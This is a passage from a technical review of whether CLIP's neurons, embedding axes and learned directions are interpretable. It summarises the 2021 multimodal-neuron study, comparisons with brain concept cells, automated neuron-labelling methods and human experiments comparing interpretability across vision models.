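Setting *y* = *x* shows that lengths don't change either, so the cosine similarities, the loss and the zero-shot answers all stay the same. CLIP can implement any such rotation because each encoder ends in a linear map, and multiplying both maps by *R* rotates all the embeddings. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and none of them affects the loss.

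The embeddings from the animal-and-place example show what this does to the meaning of a coordinate:

| Image | Original embedding | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Dog in a kitchen | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |
| Cat on a beach | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Cat in a kitchen | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−1, 0) |

In the original network, the first coordinate separates dogs from cats. After the rotation, it separates dogs on beaches from cats in kitchens and is 0 for dogs in kitchens and cats on beaches. Someone inspecting single coordinates would find an "animal" unit only in the original network, although both networks give identical answers.

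The embeddings of different trained models seem to differ by something close to a rotation. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings from three pairs of models after subtracting the mean of each cluster. Two models' embeddings of the same photograph had a cosine similarity near 0, but fitting a single rotation raised this to between 0.8 and 0.9. Although the rotation was fitted only on images, it also brought the models' text embeddings much closer together. More flexible maps matched the images better but transferred poorly to text.

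One of the three comparisons is between OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and a model trained on LAION-400M. The image-text pairs in that dataset were selected using OpenAI's CLIP, which may explain some of the agreement. The other two compare OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with SigLIP and with FLAVA, another image-text model, so the finding doesn't depend on LAION alone.

Zhao and Li show how to choose more meaningful axes after training, using a form of whitening. The method finds axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated and orders them by how much each contributes to the scores. Applied to OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with 49 classes of small photographs, it produced one axis that separated animals from flowers and fruit, and others that picked out vehicles and food. The method works only if the axes contribute unequal amounts. In the animal-and-place example, both factors contribute equally, so whitening could not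 distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones.

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), however, cites evidence that a few coordinates account for most of the separation between images and texts. A randomly chosen rotation would spread that separation over many coordinates, so something in training must favour particular axes. The loss can't be the cause, because rotating the image and text embeddings together leaves it unchanged. The optimiser is one candidate. Radford and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. But an axis that separates images from texts doesn't represent a concept in the images.

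### Where interpretable neurons are more likely

The rotation argument fails inside the network wherever an activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a 45-degree rotation first turns (1, −1) into (0, −1.41), the ReLU gives (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the 1. Rotating the activations before the ReLU therefore generally changes what the network computes, so the axes are not all equivalent during training.

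*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect by adding a ReLU to the output of contrastive models trained only on images. Without the ReLU, the images that most activated a given output coordinate often belonged to unrelated classes. With it, they were much more likely to belong to the same class, and about 90% of coordinates were zero for any one image. The loss still compared embeddings the same way, so the change came from restricting outputs to non-negative values. CLIP has no ReLU on its embedding, and these results don't show that CLIP's hidden neurons behave the same way.

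The theory gives some support for looking for interpretable units among the ResNet channels and MLP neurons rather than the coordinates of the embedding. The 64 coordinates inside an attention head are also unpromising, because only linear maps connect them to the residual stream. Even a channel or an MLP neuron may have several meanings because of superposition.

Theory does not settle whether CLIP's individual neurons are interpretable. The results on the ideal score and on shared content describe the embedding at a perfect optimum, and they identify only tables of scores or whole subspaces. Many different sets of hidden neurons could compute the same embedding, and these results do not favour any one of them. They also do not imply that hidden layers discard what captions never mention, since the network may need to detect the edge of a shadow in an early layer to recognise a dog.

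The ideal solution also gives no reason to credit the contrastive loss for interpretable units. A perfect captioning model would learn *p*(*y*|*x*), and CLIP's ideal score is the logarithm of *p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*). Both methods could therefore learn the same information from the same pairs, so any difference between their neurons would have to come from limited capacity, the architecture or the course of training.

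## Looking at single neurons: the 2021 study and what followed

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the "multimodal neurons" that OpenAI announced that year. They examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP ResNets and found such neurons in all of them. Most of their detailed work was on RN50x4, whose last layer has 2,560 neurons.

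A multimodal neuron responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of written words. The image encoder receives all of these as pictures, so the text encoder is not involved.

### How they inspected a neuron

For each neuron, Goh and colleagues looked at the images from a large dataset that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the neuron's activation. Feature visualisation works badly if a neuron responds to several kinds of image. A happiness neuron might respond to smiling faces and to the word "joy", and the visualisation may blend the two into nonsense or show only one.

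They therefore developed "faceted" feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or architecture. They collected pictures of the theme and trained a linear classifier on an earlier layer to tell them from ordinary photographs. Let *g*(*x*) be the earlier layer's activations for image *x*, *f* the function that computes the target neuron's activation from them, and *w* the classifier's weights. The method then maximises:

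$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The gradient ∇*f* measures how strongly each earlier neuron affects the target, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The second term therefore favours images that excite the target through earlier neurons associated with the theme. The face version is likely to produce a face for many different neurons, so the informative part is details such as whether the face is smiling or crying.

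The researchers also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most. All these methods show what strongly activates a neuron. For a few neurons, the researchers also studied weaker responses by dividing the range from the lowest activation to the highest into equal intervals and collecting the same number of images for each. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. One researcher then sorted the collected images into categories without seeing the activations.

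### What the last layer contains

To estimate how many neurons are interpretable, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, but each of their meanings made sense separately. The team could not interpret the remaining three neurons (6%).

The researchers sorted a selection of neurons from the four models into families. Some respond to a person, an emotion, a religion, a brand, a holiday or a fictional universe. Others respond to a style of drawing, a colour, a season or the number of times something appears in the picture. A few respond to spelling, such as words ending in "-ing".

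Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing, local wildlife and often the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. To count them, Goh and colleagues looked at the five words that most activated each neuron. In RN50x4, all five were explicitly geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. This count misses neurons with indirect associations, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". Allowing for these, they estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or as many as 8% under a broader definition.

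### The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons

The spider neuron that OpenAI described is neuron 244 in RN50x4. It responds to spiders, the written word "spider", spider-themed icons, Spider-Man, Peter Parker (Spider-Man's secret identity) and other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Goh and a colleague, Michael Petrov, found it by looking through the images that activated it most. Those images show that the neuron responds to all these things, but not how often it responds to something unrelated.

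The evidence on the Donald Trump neuron is stronger. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images from across its range of activation, which they measured in standard deviations from zero. Over 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. (Values this high are possible because strong activations are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution.) The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

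The 90% figure measures precision, not how many of the images related to Trump the neuron detects. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images related to him, and 100 images activate the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations. If 90 of those 100 are related to him, the precision is 90%, but the other 910 related images fall below the threshold.

The neuron also had negative activations for images connected with black and gay rights. Only four of the labelled images fell into this category, so the researchers collected the top ten results from an image search for each topic. Most of these produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The researchers measured these values before the layer's ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the embedding can't directly reflect how negative the neuron was.

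### How neurons combine

English has more words for emotions than the layer has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can distinguish many of them. To find out how, Goh and colleagues approximated the similarity between an image and a text as

$$s\approx\frac{v^{\top}Wt}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

where *v* contains the last layer's activations, *t* is the text embedding and *W* is a fixed matrix. For a text such as "I feel jealous", the vector *Wt* gives each neuron a weight, which indicates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score. They then used sparse logistic regression to find the few neurons that best distinguish the emotion words from one another, and removed some text-related neurons by hand.

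Jealousy corresponded to a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron, boredom to "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and surprise to "celebration" plus "shock". The approximation ignores how attention pooling weights different parts of the image, and Bu and Gandelsman's tests suggest this omission matters somewhat.

Goh and colleagues checked each combination they published by giving the network a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight. Each time, the score for the emotion word increased. This is causal evidence that the neuron can raise the score, but it tests only one neuron from each combination, and a blank image is unlike the photographs in which CLIP normally has to recognise emotions such as jealousy.

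They also trained a linear classifier for ImageNet that used only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Related classes shared neurons. For example, a bird neuron counted towards bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and an underwater neuron counted towards various water-related classes. So individual neurons carry a lot of information about ImageNet classes, although CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's labels. But training the classifier on labelled images selected the most useful neurons for each class, so the result is weak evidence about a typical neuron.

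### Conjoined meanings and biased associations

Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP respond to concepts that seem related only by spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the network may have failed to distinguish the written words early in training, and that the neuron then came to respond to other images of both things. Superposition is another possible explanation, if features that already overlap can share a neuron more easily. They also acknowledge that the overlaps might be coincidences, because each concept has many aspects that could match.

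Other neurons reflect prejudices in the training data. One responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim", and an immigration neuron responds to Latin America. To check whether the first association was limited to one neuron, the researchers compared the whole layer's activations for images of different words. They subtracted the average over 10,000 words, because all images of black text on a white background produce similar activations. After this, "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the correction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of the shared background.

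A neuron for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a model's answers prejudiced. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for hateful content could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it, but they treat such neurons as a warning sign.

### The comparison with concept cells

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's neurons with some in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted there to locate the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga later called the neurons the team had found "concept cells", according to Nautilus.

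In one session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. One neuron responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to Berry dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name.

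Such neurons were rare. Of 993 recorded signals, about a third came from single neurons and the rest from small groups. Only 132 showed a clear response to any picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same thing. Eight responded to a person or object and also to its written name, but not to other names.

The Spider-Man neuron resembles these biological neurons, but Goh and colleagues avoid the name "concept neurons" because it could lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. They prefer to think of the artificial neurons as the visual equivalent of topics in a language model. The Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence because the two often appear in the same discussions, and a "morning" neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. These associations distinguish CLIP's neurons from the hypothetical "grandmother neuron" of neuroscience, which would respond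 only to one's grandmother. CLIP also has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues didn't claim to have found grandmother neurons either. Some of the signals they recorded responded to more than one person. They also thought each neuron probably represented other things they hadn't shown pictures of, because otherwise it would take remarkable luck to find the right picture for a neuron in a short session.

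The brain evidence extends to sound, which CLIP doesn't process. Rey, Gori and colleagues presented each person through three pictures, a written name and a spoken name. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all five for Jackie Chan, and its average firing rate rose from 3.7 to 14.2 spikes per second. They argue that neurons in this region tend not to represent sensory details. The last layer of a CLIP ResNet is more mixed, with spelling and colour neurons alongside the more abstract ones.

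### Why CLIP might need such neurons

Goh and colleagues explain these neurons by the task of matching images with captions. Matching a photograph of a politician with its caption may require information about who the politician is and what people associate with them. Networks trained on text tend to develop abstract topic features. For the two encoders to agree, either the text encoder must lose these features or the image encoder must develop visual versions of them. Goh and colleagues call this effect "inverse grounding" because researchers often hope to "ground" language models by training them on images.

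This account of why CLIP represents topics is plausible, and it fits the theoretical prediction that CLIP's embedding should represent what captions mention. But it doesn't explain why a topic gets its own neuron instead of a direction shared among many neurons. How often a topic appears in the data is only part of the answer. Every CLIP model the researchers examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no United Kingdom neuron, perhaps because a Europe neuron covered it. The account also isn't specific to CLIP's loss, since the researchers thought an earlier version trained to write captions had pretty similar features.

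### How much the 76% figure shows

The confidence interval of 64% to 88% covers only the uncertainty from sampling 50 neurons. It doesn't account for the judgement of the people who classified them, who also proposed that the neurons were interpretable. They had several kinds of evidence for each neuron but didn't use outside participants.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gives some idea of how much such judgements vary. Two evaluators rated whether a proposed label matched the ten most activating images for each of 500 neurons in other vision networks, answering yes, maybe or no. They agreed on 68.4% of the neurons. One said yes and the other no for only 2.4%, so most disagreements were over borderline cases. A stricter evaluator could still have reached a noticeably different percentage.

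A neuron's most activating images also show only part of what it responds to. For the neurons with the clearest labels, Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels usually fitted images sampled from the top 0.1% by activation. In the top 1% and 5%, many images were only slightly related to the label, especially for objects and other high-level concepts.

Goh and colleagues labelled over 400 images for one of CLIP's region neurons, which they call the East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols. Its medium-strength activations, which are much more common, came mainly from images of people of African descent. Someone who saw only the top images would probably name the neuron after a place and miss its connection with ethnicity. Even the place is uncertain, since the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

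The study also covers only one late layer of the ResNets, so the 76% does not apply to earlier layers or to CLIP's vision transformers.

### Neurons in a vision transformer

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies MLP neurons in ViT-B/32. These neurons contribute negligibly to the embedding directly, so the paper measures each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution through the attention heads in later layers. This effect was largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10.

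A typical neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time. This direction lies in the space shared with text, so Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as a weighted sum of text embeddings. The texts were either common English words or descriptions of ImageNet classes. For one neuron, the words with the largest weights were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the top descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds.

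They conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. The difference could come from the architecture or the layer, but the two studies also judged neurons differently. The later study's method always returns a list of texts, even for a neuron with one broad theme. Another neuron's list included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could reasonably be summarised as "winter". Goh and colleagues would presumably count a winter neuron as interpretable, just as they accepted one that responds to spiders, superheroes and comics. Cars and yachts could likewise count as two meanings or as one topic, expensive vehicles, depending partly on the definition used.

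Short descriptions also leave out much of what these neurons do. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's direction in layer 9 with an approximation built from texts and measured ImageNet accuracy. They needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy.

### Labelling neurons automatically

ViT-L/14 has almost 100,000 MLP neurons, too many for people to inspect carefully. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, automated this kind of inspection using images in which people had marked every object, material and colour. It compared the region where a neuron was active with the marked regions and labelled the neuron with the concept that overlapped best, so it could find only concepts that someone had already marked.

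CLIP-Dissect removes this restriction by using CLIP as the labeller. It needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of possible labels, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP estimates how well each label fits each image. The method then looks for a label that fits the images that most activate the neuron, and penalises labels that fit the top images of many other neurons too. In a simplified form, the score for label *t* and neuron *k* is

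$$\text{score}(t,k)=\log\prod_{x\in B_k}p(t\mid x)-\log p(t)$$

where *B*ₖ contains the neuron's most activating images and *p*(*t*) is the average of the same product over all the neurons in the layer. Suppose a neuron has three top images, and CLIP gives these invented probabilities:

| Label | Probability for each image | Product | Average over neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.0004 | 4.5 |
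| "picture" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

"Picture" fits the images better, but it fits every other neuron's images equally well, so the neuron's label is "spider". The full version uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those lower in the ranking.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the correct label for each output neuron is the name of its class. With the class names as options, CLIP-Dissect chose correctly for 95% of these neurons. Hidden neurons have no correct label to compare with, so the two evaluators rated the labels CLIP-Dissect gave them. The average score was 0.655, counting yes as 1 and maybe as 0.5. Some errors came from confusing a property with the objects that have it. A neuron that probably detects stripes received the label "zebra", and one that seems to detect blue received "underwater".

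Oikarinen and Weng also set a minimum score for calling a neuron interpretable, chosen so that the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 77.8% of the neurons they labelled in the ImageNet ResNet-50 were interpretable. This figure can't be compared directly with Goh and colleagues' 76%, because the criteria and layers differ. But a high percentage is not, on its own, evidence that CLIP is unusual, since this network had learned only from ImageNet's class labels.

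Later methods try to find better labels by testing them on new images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a label and an image generator to make five pictures of it. The label's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores to suggest a better label, and the process usually runs for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search moved from the early candidates "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

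They compared LINE with other methods on ResNets and vision transformers, but not on CLIP. The AUC in the table below is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a control image does. The correlation is between the neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for the label across a whole dataset.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
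| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

A software bug affected the results for Describe-and-Dissect on the vision transformers. LINE has an advantage in the AUC test because it searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the test used the same image generator as LINE. LINE's lead shrank but did not disappear when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different generator. They also acknowledge that AUC fails some standard checks for such measures.

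The correlations are tiny, even for the best method. A label can reliably name something that excites a neuron but be of very little use for predicting how active the neuron will be on an ordinary image. The labels are much less useful for this than one would expect from the AUC.

### Using CLIP to label CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng say their method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well. They applied it to networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes, so CLIP's mistakes were separate from those of the network under study. If the network under study is also CLIP, the model that labels its neurons may share the confusions that the labels are supposed to reveal.

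Suppose a CLIP neuron responds to photographs of pizza and to photographs of dogs with the word "pizza" written over them. The labeller also responds to the written word, so it scores all the images highly for "pizza" and gives the neuron that label, whereas a person would notice that half the pictures contain no food.

Using a different model from the same family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels units from CLIP models with another CLIP model, trained on DataComp's data, and scores the labels with SigLIP. All these models learned to match web images with their captions, so they may make similar errors. LINE doesn't use CLIP to score labels, but its image generator is a version of Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder.

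Gandelsman and colleagues wanted to know what a neuron adds to the image embedding. CLIP's own text encoder is the right tool for this because CLIP compares the image embedding with that encoder's text embeddings. A neuron that moves the image embedding towards "yacht" raises CLIP's score for "yacht", even if the images that activate the neuron contain no boats.

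## Experiments with people: are CLIP's units easier to understand than other models'?

Goh and colleagues' figure of 76% came from researchers who judged the neurons of one CLIP network, so it can't show whether CLIP's units are easier to understand than other models'. To compare models, researchers have to give people the same test for several networks. Most such tests ask people to predict how a unit will respond to new images.

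### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a large experiment of this kind for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. Two new images appeared between these sets, and the participant had to choose the one that activated the unit more. For example, if the first nine images all contained stripes and none of the other nine did, a zebra would be a better choice than a horse. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

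The researchers tested nine models. Seven had trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), DenseNet, WideResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT-B, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. The other two were CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which the paper describes as trained on 400 million LAION pairs. The researchers chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that wide layers would not dominate the sample. In the vision transformers, they used only MLP layers. They tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. About 76,000 of those responses passed quality checks.

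With natural images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and the CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B scored about the same as the ImageNet versions. No model did better than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest of the nine. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Their results are good evidence against a large overall advantage for CLIP, but CLIP could still be better by a few points.

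They also tried replacing the natural examples with synthetic ones made by feature visualisation, for all models except the vision transformers. Participants did worse with the synthetic examples for every model tested. Goh and colleagues relied partly on feature visualisation, although their "faceted" version may be more helpful than the one in this experiment.

The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the correct answer was always an image that ranked between 181st and 200th for the unit among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The researchers then made the task harder for the two ResNet-50s by taking the more activating image from the 99th percentile, where about 12,800 images activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply for both networks and fell further at the 95th percentile. With synthetic examples, which they tried only on the ordinary ResNet-50,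 accuracy was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile.

A unit's score on the easy task did not predict well how much its score would fall on the harder task. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that labels describe a neuron's very strongest images much better than its top 1%. The participants had learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but much less about how it ordinarily behaves.

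### Why the layer matters

CLIP differs from the other models even though their averages are similar. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated the rank correlation between a layer's position in the network and the average score of its units. A positive correlation means that later layers tend to be easier to understand.

| Architecture | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
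| ViT-B | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Only the two CLIP correlations were statistically significant. For the other five models, they ranged from −0.16 to 0.28.

Goh and colleagues studied only the last convolutional layer, where CLIP's units should be easiest to understand, given this trend. Suppose scores rise steadily from 70% in a CLIP network's first layer to 90% in its last, while an ImageNet network scores 80% in every layer. Both networks would average 80%, but someone who inspected only the last layer would conclude that CLIP was much more interpretable.

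These numbers are invented, and the correlations don't show that CLIP's late layers beat those of other networks. The experiment also had too few units per layer to test this well. A later experiment reused 80 of its ResNet-50 units, which came from 43 layers, or about two per layer. The researchers suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and earlier ones less so. But the CLIP models also learned from captions and with a contrastive loss, and either could be the reason.

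### An automated version of the test

Testing every unit with people would be extremely expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an automated index of interpretability and checked it against people's answers to the two-choice task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task itself in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

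Their method compares each new image *q* with the strongly activating examples *E*⁺ and the weakly activating examples *E*⁻. If *s* is the average similarity between an image and a set of examples, then the method first calculates

$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

This is positive if the image looks more like the strongly activating examples. The probability of choosing the correct image *q*⁺ over the other image *q*⁻ is

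$$p=\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right)$$

The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. With cosine similarities, that would keep every probability below 66%, but many of the published scores are much higher. For example, the correct image might have a similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other image has 0.3 and 0.4. Δ is then 0.2 for the correct image and −0.1 for the other, so dividing by 0.16 gives a *p* of about 87%. A unit's score is its average *p* over 20 such tasks.

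The similarities come from DreamSim, which combines vision networks and is tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. Some of those networks had CLIP-style training, so DreamSim might slightly favour CLIP's units.

The score predicts people's answers well, with a correlation of 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that were predicted to be easiest and hardest, then showed them to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better than usual on the "easy" units and worse on the "hard" ones.

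They then scored over 70 million units in 835 models. According to the paper, all the models had at least some training on ImageNet labels. The models' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower. GoogLeNet ranked highest. In the chart of the results, CLIP's ResNet-50 appears to rank second among the nine models from the 2023 experiment, and its ViT-B/32 last. This is hard to explain if CLIP training makes neurons more interpretable in general, though the training might help in one architecture and not in the other.

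Comparing so many models also showed that interpretability varies with depth outside CLIP. Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers tended to score higher too. The last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet is both late and wide, so its fairly high proportion of interpretable neurons might not be special to CLIP.

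A unit can score highly while representing something simple. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above 50%, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average rose to about 93% after one pass through the ImageNet data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple colours and shapes and later replaces them with features that are harder to recognise. The test could also give a multimodal neuron a low score even if a person would understand it immediately, because the test relies on visual similarity, and a photograph of a spider, the printed word "spider" and a drawing of Spider-Man look very different.

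### Neurons compared with directions

These tests assume that the neuron is the right unit to examine. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked whether people understand learned directions better than neurons. They tested two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16, but not CLIP.

They matched each of 80 neurons per network with a direction from the same layer. To find each direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative values. This gave ten directions, and they picked the one that was strongest for the most images. Participants then did the two-choice task with either the neuron or the direction.

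Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes answer by recognising types of object. If the strong examples were all fish and the weak ones all dogs, a participant could choose the new fish without knowing whether the unit responded to scales, fins or water. In a second version, the researchers therefore chose weak examples from the same ImageNet classes as the strong ones, or from related classes.

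| Test | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the directions better than the neurons in all three tests, and the directions' scores rose towards the later layers. The selection may have helped the directions somewhat, because the researchers took the most common of ten patterns for each direction but chose the neurons without regard to clarity. The researchers also say their controls for object type were only partly successful.

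*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also supports this conclusion. It reports that for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, explanations based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) were better than those based on neurons. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic improvement over the layer's own neurons when they applied their automated score to the latents of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. They describe this comparison as exploratory.

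The choice of unit can also change which network looks more interpretable. With matched classes, ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same on neurons, but ResNet-50 scored clearly higher on directions. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign of more superposition. CLIP could similarly represent more features than an ImageNet classifier in the same number of neurons, in which case a test on neurons would underestimate how well people could understand its features.

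### Answering without useful examples

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the two-choice task. They took units from the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 of the 2023 experiment and replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation ranking. Those images reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have been right about 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

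The weak examples must have helped participants. If these examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, a participant can pick the other image without knowing what the unit detects. This shortcut helped more with one network than with the other, so raw scores from different networks aren't fully comparable.

The 2023 scores were about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline, fewer than ViT-B/32 could have. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of the points available above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9%. The two are practically equal by this measure, so the baselines are better evidence that the raw scores are inflated than that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.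 Nobody has published such baselines for the CLIP models in the 2023 experiment, and their scores might need a different correction.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others and tested the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. These latents are directions learned from a model's activations. The study compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images and text. All were Base size except one of the supervised models, the smaller ViT-S.

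The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final patch tokens for the ImageNet training images, and a linear classifier on each model to recognise ImageNet classes. For each of 559 ImageNet images covering a wide range of classes, they then chose the three latents that contributed most to the classifier's answer.

Participants saw a synthetic image that excited the latent, nine natural images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those images it was active. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image. The researchers call success at this "localizability". In the other task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 13,400 responses from 377 participants passed the quality checks.

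The pointing score depends on how the activation at the clicked place ranks among all the places in the image. If *p* is the fraction of places with lower activation, and *m* is the same fraction for the image's mean activation, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p<m\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a latent is active only on a bird's beak, so that activation is below the mean in 80% of the image. A click at the 90th percentile of activation scores 0.75 and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. A click on a place with average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues say is chance. But random clicks would average 0.35 in this example, and less for an even smaller feature. The formula therefore gives no advantage to models whose latents are active in small areas.

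The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. "Plausibility" is the average cosine similarity, measured with CLIP's ViT-B/16, between the description and image crops around the places where the latent was most active. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, measured with a text-only language model. The table gives the median for each model, with the pointing score multiplied by 100.

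| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

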